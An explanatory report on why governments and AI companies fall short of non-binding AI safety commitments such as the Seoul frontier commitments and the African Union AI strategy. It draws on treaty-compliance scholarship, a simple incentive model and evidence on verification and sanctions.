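# Implementation gaps in non-binding AI safety frameworks, and whether verification can close them

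## What is a non-binding framework, and what counts as an implementation gap?

A non-binding AI safety framework is a set of commitments, principles or guidelines that governments or companies adopt without taking on any legal duty. Lawyers call such frameworks soft law when states adopt them with one another, in contrast to the hard law of statutes and treaties. In the World Bank paper *Global Trends in AI Governance*, Appaya and Ng (2024) count non-binding international agreements, national AI principles and technical standards as soft law, and class companies' own promises separately as industry self-governance. They value soft law for its adaptability but criticise it for offering high-level principles where a statute would set out rights and responsibilities. They also warn that companies' promises risk "ethics-washing", a public show of ethics with little substance.

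An implementation gap is the difference between what a framework's adopters promised to do and what they have done. This definition is hard to apply because many of the promises are vague and much of the conduct they cover takes place inside companies and ministries, where outsiders may be unable to tell whether a promise was kept. An adopter can also visibly keep a promise without making anyone safer.

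### The main AI instruments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. They consist of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. In February 2024, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, mainly for organisations that build or use AI systems. That July, the African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy, which sets out what member states should build up between 2025 and 2030.

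Other instruments target the companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") models. In July 2023 seven of them agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which include security testing before release, partly by independent experts. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. In October 2023 the G7 governments issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a list of eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. The latest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called the accord morally binding. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but creates no new regulatory requirements,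 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), usually known as the Seoul commitments, came between these. They make a good test case because they include a promise to produce a specific document by a set date. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the commitments, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more companies joined later. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) is a separate text, by ten governments and the European Union. The signatories of the commitments agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

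The companies make eight numbered commitments. They will assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle (I). They will set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards (II), describe the safeguards that keep risks within those thresholds (III), and set out what they will do if a model reaches one (IV). Under commitment IV, if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies will also keep investing in their ability to carry out these commitments (V), and will adhere to them, with staff and resources assigned (VI). They will be open about implementation, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society (VII). They will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging the risks, the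 framework and the company's adherence to it (VIII).

Because commitment VIII includes the words "if at all", a signatory that involves no outsiders can satisfy it by saying so. The companies agreed to share with their home governments, "as appropriate", what they cannot publish, but no one is responsible for checking any of it. The companies may also change their approach, provided they publicly explain why.

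### "Ratified but non-binding"

Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, ratification is one of the acts by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The phrase "ratified but non-binding", which people sometimes use to describe international texts, therefore contradicts itself if taken literally. The document's title does not matter. According to the Samoa Ombudsman's *Definition of key terms* (2022), an instrument is binding when the parties intended it to create legal rights and duties, and only states and international organisations can conclude a treaty. A company's promise to a government is therefore never a treaty, however formally it is signed. "Ratification" can also refer to a domestic step that a state's constitution may require, and South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, warns against confusing that step with the international act.

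The phrase must therefore mean something else, and it covers two different cases. One is a text that governments adopted or endorsed but that required no ratification, such as the UNESCO Recommendation or the African Union strategy. The other is a treaty that states ratified and are bound by, but that nobody monitors or enforces. The two cases need different remedies. A government can give an endorsed strategy legal force by writing it into statute, whereas a ratified treaty already has legal force and needs a body to check compliance.

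Whether a text binds and whether anyone checks it are thus separate questions, and all four combinations exist:

| | An outside body checks | No outside body checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Chemical Weapons Convention: inspectors from a standing organisation visit declared chemical plants | Biological Weapons Convention: the ban is law for its parties, but it has no inspectorate |
| **Non-binding** | Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force on money laundering: member governments assess one another and publish the results | Seoul commitments: companies describe their own conduct |

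The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, uses peer review, in which experts from other members of a scheme assess one government or company. Its recommendations are not a treaty, so compliance can be checked without one. The White House Accord falls somewhere between the two lower cells. Its signatories have promised an outside audit and given themselves until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

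### Keeping a promise, and showing it

Legal scholars distinguish implementation, compliance and effectiveness, and Raustiala's *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* devotes a section to the three. In Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds by February 2025. Implementation is the work of carrying out that promise, which includes assigning people, drafting the document, and deciding at what point a model's help with, say, a biological weapon would be intolerable. Compliance means that a company's conduct matches the promise, so the document is public by the deadline and contains the thresholds. There is an implementation gap if a company does much of the work but misses the deadline, or publishes on time but leaves out the thresholds.

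A commitment is effective if carrying it out changes the problem it was written for. A party can comply without any such change, as Russia did under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set greenhouse gas emission targets against a 1990 baseline. Russia's economy had collapsed since 1990 and its emissions had fallen with it, so the country had already achieved huge reductions, as *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* recounts. A Seoul signatory could similarly comply by setting thresholds that none of its models will ever reach, or by writing down what it was already doing. A company can also break a commitment and still make people safer, for example by publishing its framework three months late and then holding back a dangerous model.

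Outsiders can learn what adopters do through reporting, monitoring and verification. Reporting is an adopter's own account of what it has done, as when a company publishes its framework and states that it has tested its models against the thresholds. Monitoring is the regular collection, by anyone, of information on what adopters do. For example, METR, a nonprofit that specialises in testing AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that records whether each Seoul signatory has published a framework. In verification, someone other than the adopter checks whether the adopter's account is true, using evidence the adopter does not control.

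The publication half of the Seoul promise takes a minute to verify, because anyone can open the company's website. The half about thresholds matters more for safety but is harder to verify, because an outsider would have to repeat the tests on the model or see the original results in a form the company could not have edited.

Even deciding whether a company has published a framework takes some judgement. IBM, according to METR, has summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, while Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Such decisions are usually made consistent by breaking a general commitment into indicators, which are specific questions with definite answers. Did the company publish a document on severe risks by February 2025? Does the document contain a threshold, and could an outsider work out whether a model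 had crossed it? (The Seoul text requires that it be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.) Other pledges in the same text, such as those "to work toward information sharing" and to invest in cybersecurity, are hard to turn into indicators because almost any activity would satisfy them.

If a company publishes nothing about its tests, an outsider can record that nobody has shown the company kept its promise, but not that the company broke it. A score that treats missing evidence as a broken promise will overstate the gap for secretive companies and may understate it for companies that publish confident reports.

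### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists several more. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, emphasizes that a developer settles its thresholds, tests and safeguards before it builds the model. The developer therefore makes these decisions before it has a finished product it would like to sell.

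The core of such a framework is a chain of if-then rules. The company starts with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to a catastrophe, such as an amateur using a chatbot's advice to make a weapon. It then defines a capability threshold, the point at which a model could make that path realistic, and tests its models to see how close they are. If a model reaches the threshold, the company's own rules require safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place while the model is still in development.

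METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve company frameworks that were public in December 2025 and finds nine recurring elements:

| Element | What the company sets down | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The abilities at which a model would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
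| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access to a model and on its dangerous uses | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When the company will stop a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When the company will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside the company and from outside | 12 |
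| Updates | How the company will revise the policy | 12 |

Every company described how it would change its policy, but a third did not state when they would stop developing a model. (Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR read.) Even where an element is present, the wording can be loose. xAI's document sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative thresholds, which it defends as flexible while the understanding of these risks is still changing. That is a fair point about the science, but a reviewer then has to argue over what "meaningful uplift" means before deciding whether a model provides it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard by an advocacy group, is harsher. It says the frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits or a clear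 statement of who decides.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish, and comply with one.

### Compliance reviews and adequacy reviews

A published framework states what a company intends to do, but most people have little way to see whether the company does it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information asymmetry between the people who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including customers, governments, rival developers, and even the company's own board, senior managers and employees on other projects. As a remedy, the paper proposes compliance reviews, in which an outside party assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review instead assesses whether the framework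 would be good enough if followed.

Suppose a framework commits a company to test every new model for biological risk before release, and to add safeguards if the model helps novices. A reviewer checking compliance would use dated test records to see whether the company tested the model before release and added any safeguards required. A reviewer checking adequacy would ask whether the tests could detect the danger, whether the threshold for adding safeguards is in the right place, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined person. A company with strict rules may fail a compliance review and still pose less risk than a company that passes easily because its framework permits almost anything. Compliance reviews on their own therefore give companies some reason to promise less.

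Homewood and colleagues deliberately write "review" rather than "audit". A compliance audit usually concerns legal obligations, follows a more formal procedure and offers more assurance than a compliance review, which usually concerns a standard that an organisation has set for itself. An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion. It depends on how much the auditor saw and how little it took on trust. A reviewer who has read only a company's public documents and organisation chart can offer little assurance. Interviews with staff, internal reports and direct access to the technical systems each allow a firmer conclusion, but they cost more and increase the risk of leaks. As of May 2025, when Homewood and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews of their frameworks.

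## Why do governments and companies adopt commitments they do not carry out?

Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about why states fail to do what they have agreed to do. They focus mainly on treaties, and most of their evidence comes from arms control, trade, pollution and human rights. Their explanations still apply to AI, because a ministry that lacks the staff to meet a treaty deadline will miss a deadline in a voluntary strategy for the same reason. It matters which explanation is right, because an adopter that lacks staff would benefit from help but one that never meant to keep its promise would not.

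### Vague wording, lack of capacity and lack of time

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, gave the most charitable explanation, that states seldom break their agreements on purpose. They assume that states generally try to comply, and admit that nobody can prove it, because there is no clear way to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find the assumption plausible for three reasons. Officials save effort by following an existing rule instead of weighing its pros and cons again each time. States help to write the treaties they join and need not join one that harms them. Officials also feel obliged to obey the law. That last reason is weaker for a non-binding framework, and the second applies less to adopters that signed a text others had already written, such as the companies that joined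 the Seoul commitments late.

If most failures are not deliberate, their causes may be the ones Chayes and Chayes propose: vague wording, lack of capacity and lack of time.

Commitments are often vague because negotiators who cannot agree choose wording that each side can interpret in its own way. The parties then test how loosely they can interpret it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to place their early-warning radars on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the border, and eventually admitted that this radar was a breach.

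The United States used the vagueness of the same treaty differently. The treaty banned tests of space-based missile-defence "components", and the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of such a system. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against internal rules about what counted as a component. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. An AI company that uses unpublished tests to decide whether its model has crossed its own threshold is in much the same position, because it may be sincere but outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its promise.

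More detailed wording helps only up to a point. Chayes and Chayes compare detailed treaties to the American tax code, where precision creates loopholes because people assume that anything a list leaves out is allowed.

Capacity matters more for some promises than for others. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent means changing what power stations and drivers do, which takes legislation, regulators, scientific staff and money. Many government commitments on AI are of the second kind, since private companies build and use most of the systems.

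The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how a lack of capacity can keep states from meeting their commitments. Four years after its signature, only about half of the member states had fully met their duty to report their annual consumption of the chemicals. A group of experts set up by the parties found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries without the expertise to collect the data. Threatening these states would have achieved little. Chayes and Chayes report that strenuous efforts by the parties and the treaty's secretariat had some success, and that the Protocol was the first treaty whose parties undertook to pay a significant part of developing countries' extra costs.

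Finally, large changes take years, so an assessment made soon after adoption exaggerates the gap. The African Union's AI strategy runs to 2030. A government that has carried out little of it by 2026 may be failing or may be at an early stage of a slow process, and a single count of finished tasks will not distinguish the two.

### Commitments that require little

Chayes and Chayes concluded that sanctions matter less than help, discussion and persuasion. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that this conclusion rests on a biased sample. They agree that states mostly comply with treaties and that few treaties have strong penalties. But they compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She hears about as many mistakes at their concerts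 as at concerts in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues therefore judge an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many celebrated treaties look shallow by this measure. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Even the Montreal Protocol looks shallow to them, because most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it.

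They use a model of two countries with high tariffs to show why depth matters. Both countries gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other keeps its word. The only deterrent is that the other country will raise its own tariffs in response. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the general result is that deeper agreements need heavier punishment.

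Downs and colleagues also find this pattern outside the model. In trade and European integration, where cooperation has steadily deepened, enforcement grew along with it. For example, the old trade rules let a country that lost a dispute veto the penalty, until the World Trade Organization abolished that veto. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. Some of its terms, such as "naval base", were vague, but neither vague wording nor a lack of capacity can explain why two American aircraft carriers came to about 36,000 tons when the limit for carriers of their type was 33,000.

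The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are counterexamples, because they produced deep cuts without strong penalties. Downs and colleagues can only reply that the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to say what would have happened otherwise. Their central point still holds, and it applies directly to AI. A Seoul signatory that only wrote down its existing practice may accurately score well for compliance, but that score is poor evidence that the company would keep a promise that required it to give up a product.

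### Adoption for the sake of reputation

Both accounts assume that adopters are at least partly sincere. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, argue that governments often ratify human rights treaties as "window dressing". Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six main UN human rights treaties by 1992, but its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Chayes and Chayes also accept that some states joined human rights treaties without any serious intention of complying.

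Ratifying a treaty makes a government look respectable. The committees that monitor these treaties collect and circulate information but cannot enforce anything, so the government gives up almost nothing in return. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that ratification can even make matters worse, because a government that has signed is harder to criticise and outside pressure eases.

They call their overall finding a "paradox of empty promises" because the promises that do harm also do some good. Activists can quote a government's commitments back at it, and this pressure is more effective because human rights are an established global norm. The study's statistical analysis of government repression from 1976 to 1999 supports both halves of the argument. But signing may not have caused the worse repression, since a government facing criticism over its abuses has a particular reason to sign something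 and may have been about to become more repressive anyway.

Intent is also very hard to establish in a single case. An AI company that signs a pledge for the publicity and then does nothing may have as little to show at the deadline as one that signs in good faith and then loses the team that was supposed to carry the pledge out. The point about activists carries over most clearly from human rights. A public pledge gives journalists, employees and legislators a standard that the company chose for itself, and they can use it even if the company never took it seriously.

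### Competition

A company may also want to keep its promise but be unable to bear the losses of doing so alone. Suppose two AI developers have each promised to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold. If one holds its model back and the other does not, the cautious company loses customers, investors and perhaps staff, and a dangerous model reaches the market anyway. If one company holds back, the other can take the whole market by releasing its model. Each company therefore does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept it.

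Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, and the tariff model of Downs and colleagues is an example. Chayes and Chayes think scholars overestimate the problem. They follow the economist Mancur Olson, who pointed out that a party will keep contributing to a common good if its share of the benefit exceeds its contribution, even when others contribute nothing. They also observe that agreements tend to survive a fair amount of cheating and collapse only when cheating reaches a critical level or a major party commits a particularly flagrant breach. The United States, for instance, stayed in the missile treaty throughout the dispute over Krasnoyarsk.

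Olson's condition is fairly easy to meet for cheap safety measures. A developer that protects its trained model from thieves benefits directly, whatever its rivals do. The condition is much harder to meet for a promise not to release a finished product, because the company bears the whole cost and everyone shares the benefit.

### The case for soft law

Governments, firms and activists often prefer soft law, even though non-binding promises are easy to break. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, use the term broadly, so it also covers binding texts that are vague or that no outside party applies. They argue that different forms of law are better in different circumstances.

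One advantage of soft law is speed. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an otherwise favourable account of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, acknowledges that treaty negotiations are expensive, may fail or produce an unworkable text, and bring benefits only much later. Governments negotiated over the law of the sea for more than ten years, and the United States, which had sponsored the talks, then rejected the result. AI models change far too quickly for negotiations that long.

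Soft law also attracts more adopters. All 193 members of UNESCO could adopt its Recommendation on AI without each having to ratify a treaty. AI companies could not have joined a treaty.

The claim that soft law can be more ambitious is harder to assess. A government that faces a penalty for failure will promise only what it is confident of delivering, but without the penalty it can aim higher. An adopter that carries out sixty of a hundred promised measures has done more than one that carries out all forty it promised, even though its implementation gap is larger. A wide gap therefore does not prove that a framework has failed. But Downs and colleagues would ask whether the adopter would have taken the sixty measures anyway.

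Defenders of soft law also hope that weak commitments will lead to stronger ones. The best example is the protection of the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a convention that was legally binding but contained no substantive obligations, only duties such as cooperating in research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase those chemicals out by then. Chayes and Chayes point out that scientists had meanwhile come to agree about the damage the chemicals were doing, so the convention was not the only reason for progress.

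Other non-binding agreements have stayed weak. In 2010 the World Health Organization's members adopted a voluntary code on recruiting doctors and nurses from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that four years later, most people interviewed in four high-income countries said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Interviews eleven months after adoption had produced almost the same answer. Lack of time therefore does not seem to have been the problem, although these were the opinions of informants in only four countries.

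### A simple model of the decision

A small model helps to show how these explanations fit together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It borrows its reasoning from the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs what he gains against the chance and the size of the punishment. An adopter carries out its commitment if

b + pL > c

Here b is the adopter's own benefit from carrying out the commitment, and c is the cost of doing so. If the adopter does not carry it out, someone finds out with probability p, and the adopter then suffers a loss L, which can be a fine, a cancelled contract or a damaged reputation.

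Suppose the cost of carrying out a commitment is 10, the adopter's own benefit is 2 and the loss if it is caught not doing so is 40. If p is the chance of detection, the adopter will carry out the commitment when 2 + 40p is greater than 10, so p has to be more than 0.2. Now suppose the loss is only 5. Even if detection is certain, the benefit and the avoided loss add up to 7, which is still less than 10. An auditor could then find and publish every failure without changing what the adopter does.

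| Situation | b | p | L | c | b + pL | Does the adopter carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare checks, heavy loss | 2 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 | 6 | No |
| More frequent checks, heavy loss | 2 | 0.3 | 40 | 10 | 14 | Yes |
| Certain detection, light loss | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 7 | No |
| No checks, shallow commitment | 2 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| More frequent checks, heavy loss, rivals do not comply | 2 | 0.3 | 40 | 25 | 14 | No |

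The row for the shallow commitment illustrates the point about the orchestras. Compliance is perfect even though nobody checks it, because keeping the promise takes almost no effort.

In the last row, carrying out the commitment costs 25 instead of 10 because rivals that ignore it take the company's customers. With these numbers, each company complies if its rivals comply and stops if they stop. Both outcomes are stable, so a company's decision depends heavily on what it believes about the others. If nobody checked, no company would comply even when its rivals did, because its own benefit of 2 would not cover the cost of 10. A check can therefore turn a prisoners' dilemma into a situation where companies cooperate as long as each can see the others cooperating.

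The designers of a framework can change some of these quantities. Guzman (2003) lists tools states can use to make their promises more credible, including formal treaties instead of soft law, compulsory dispute settlement, and monitoring. All of them increase the loss a state can expect from a violation. In the model, monitoring raises p, and the other two mainly affect L.

Chayes and Chayes would object that exposure can deter without any sanction. Downs and colleagues quote them as saying that likely discovery reduces what a cheat can expect to gain. A state that secretly builds a forbidden weapon, for example, loses its advantage once its neighbours find out and respond. The model can include this lost advantage in L. But the argument depends on somebody reacting, a point Downs and colleagues make by citing Fred Iklé's classic article on arms control, "After Detection—What?".

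The model leaves out anyone who cannot pay. Suppose a ministry has 3 units of money to spend on a commitment that costs 10. Certain detection and a loss of 40 would bring the left-hand side to 42, giving the ministry good reason to comply, but it still could not. A larger penalty would make it poorer. The countries that could not report their chemical consumption under the Montreal Protocol were in this position, and no combination of p and L would have helped them.

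The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. If the wording is vague, a reviewer will sometimes find fault with an adopter that did what it promised. Suppose the reviewer finds fault with half of the adopters that failed and 40 percent of those that complied. Complying then reduces the risk of an adverse finding by only 10 percentage points. With a loss of 40, that reduction is worth 4. Adding the adopter's own benefit of 2 gives 6, which is less than the cost of 10. If the wording were clear and there were no false findings, the reduction would be 50 points and the total would be 22. Clear wording therefore strengthens the incentive to comply as much as frequent checks do.

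### What studies of treaties have found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on these arguments. The researchers searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies of treaty effects, converted the results to a common statistical scale, and combined those of the 82 better-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

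Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit overall in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), and some treaties may even have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief on the same research, Poirier and Hoffman report that the worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, the explanation Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had given.

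For treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers also examined four features that negotiators can choose to include. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing bodies, were associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency requirements were not.

This suggests that checks will not work without sanctions, as the model predicts when L is small, but the evidence is not conclusive. Much treaty oversight consists of committees that gather and publish information, like the human rights bodies that Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe. A committee that mostly reads governments' own reports hardly raises the chance of detection. An average across treaties with some form of oversight is therefore weak evidence about inspectors who can visit a site and examine the records. Failing to find an association also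 does not prove that there is none, and Poirier and Hoffman say that the quality and breadth of the research must improve.

The study is also limited to multilateral treaties, so it includes no voluntary frameworks or company promises. A company caught breaking a promise may lose more than a state would, because its customers and investors can leave, or it may lose less, if its customers do not care.

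Most of the underlying studies are also observational, since nobody can assign treaties to countries at random. States decide which treaties to join, and negotiators decide which treaties will have sanctions. States that already intend to comply may be more willing to accept sanctions, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. This is the same selection problem as with the school orchestras. The success of trade treaties may have a similar explanation, because a country hurt by a broken trade promise can usually retaliate with tariffs.

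Hoffman and colleagues measured effectiveness, so a treaty that achieved nothing counts as a failure in their results even if states carried it out in full.

The timing of treaties' effects is more encouraging for soft law. The effects were largest in studies that measured them from the date of signature, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues infer that treaties work more by changing what governments regard as normal than through their legal force. If so, a non-binding text could have some of the same effect. But Poirier and Hoffman also report signs that treaties negotiated among more countries had smaller effects, perhaps because a larger group has to weaken its text to reach agreement. Soft law that attracts many adopters may therefore have less effect.

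Research on companies also supports sanctions. Rechtschaffen (2000) reviewed the enforcement of American environmental law and concluded that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions. He proposed combining sanctions with mandatory disclosure and more help for companies that are trying to comply. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, warn that outside penalties can make parties less willing to cooperate voluntarily. They cite studies of contracts between individuals that provide some evidence of this effect. An AI company might, for instance, tell a friendly reviewer about a failed safety test but hide it from one who could fine the company.

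### Which remedy fits which cause

Chayes and Chayes matched remedies to causes. They proposed better dispute settlement where wording is vague, and technical and financial help where capacity is lacking. The table below extends their approach to the other causes and relates each cause to the model. Several causes can affect a single framework at once.

| Cause | What it does in the model | Remedy |
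|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Reviewers cannot tell failure from compliance, so a check changes little | Indicators with definite answers, and someone with authority to settle what the text means |
| Lack of money or staff | The adopter cannot pay c, whatever its incentives | Funding, training and technical help |
| Lack of time | c is high at first and falls later | Staged deadlines, with progress measured at each stage |
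| Shallow commitment | c is close to zero, so compliance is high and proves little | Adequacy reviews and more demanding commitments, with heavier consequences for breaking them |
| Adoption for reputation | p and L are both low | Verification, together with a real loss for those who fail |
| Competition | c rises when rivals do not comply | The same rules and checks for all competitors at the same time, with results that each can see |

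## How far have governments carried out international and regional AI frameworks?

### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is easier to check than most similar frameworks because it sets a timetable. It covers fifteen areas of action, from datasets and startups to safety standards, and splits the work into two phases. In 2025 and 2026, member states should write national AI strategies, set up AI governance arrangements and start raising money. The Union will review progress in 2027, and work on the core projects starts in 2028. An assessment at the end of 2026 can therefore cover governments' preparations but not the projects' results.

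Most of Africa's 54 states have started work on a national AI strategy, but fewer than half have published or adopted one. When the African Union adopted its plan in July 2024, it listed six countries with a stand-alone strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The number has grown since, but counts differ. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which presents an index by the Nairobi legal organisation Lawyers Hub, reports about 15 countries with an adopted national framework and 24 drafting one. Biometric Update's *Africa's AI ambitions depend on stronger digital public infrastructure, expert says* cites a tracker that had 22 published strategies and 21 in draft in April 2026. The counts may differ partly because they define a strategy differently. For example, Kimumwe, writing for the digital-rights organisation CIPESA in July 2026, dates Ghana's strategy to October 2022, yet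 Ghana was not among the Union's six.

Some African governments are late in finishing their national AI strategies and policies. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 30 November that Gabon was still completing its strategy, with the first of the five years almost over. Mozambique's strategy was in its final drafting phase in June, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *Mozambique moves to govern AI as more African states build laws* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Infrastructure Becomes Africa's Next Strategic Investment Battleground* (2026) notes that South Africa withdrew a draft policy that contained AI-generated references and is aiming for a revised one in January 2027. These look like delays rather than refusals. It is also hard to say how much of the progress is due to the African Union, since Mozambique, for instance, also had support from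 UNESCO, the European Union and the World Bank.

The Union's strategy planned for it to track all this itself, through an AI readiness index, an online dashboard and the 2027 review. But member states will evaluate their own progress, including their budgets and targets, and the dashboard will draw on data from those states, regional observatories and other studies. This is mostly reporting, and nobody has the job of verifying it. The 2027 review is meant to refine the indicators and improve implementation, so it need not name the governments that have fallen behind.

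Many of the listed actions, such as raising awareness and sharing experience, are also so broad that almost any event would count as carrying them out. A few are concrete, including an annual conference on AI safety and security and two forums on financing between 2025 and 2030.

The African Union's publications about its own work describe activity more than results. In a press release carried by Future Media News (2025), the Union said it was supporting member states through a five-year implementation plan. PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*, from the Union's infrastructure programme, describes a high-level meeting with participants from more than 40 countries. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) called for public monitoring so that outsiders could verify progress.

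Two outside indexes partly fill this gap. For the Lawyers Hub index, 97 researchers working in their home countries scored all 54 states on 80 indicators. Every part of the continent scored highest on strategy and vision and lowest on implementation and impact. This doesn't necessarily mean that governments are behind, because they have to write a strategy before they can carry it out. A continent in the second year of a five-year plan would probably score this way even if it were on schedule. The implementation indicators may also be harder to meet. Lawyers Hub rarely found budgets protected by law, independent oversight bodies or working systems for measuring progress. This is stronger evidence of weak implementation, since governance bodies and fundraising belong to the plan's first phase and lack of time only partly explains the shortfall.

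The other source is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assesses each country's rules. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that the index found no legal framework for 79.5 percent of the indicators it assessed in Africa, fully binding rules for 4.68 percent, and something in between for the remaining 16 percent or so. African countries scored 21.79 out of 100 on average, below a world average of only 35.

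### Kenya's budget

Kenya's AI strategy is unusual because the government estimated its cost. The estimate is KSh 152 billion, over a billion US dollars, for 2025 to 2030, or about KSh 30 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. Kimumwe found no dedicated line for the strategy in the 2026/27 national budget. The entire allocation for information and communications technology was KSh 8.6 billion, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online. Even all of that money would have covered only 28 percent of the strategy's average annual cost. If one of the five years passes without funding, the average for the other four rises to KSh 38 billion.

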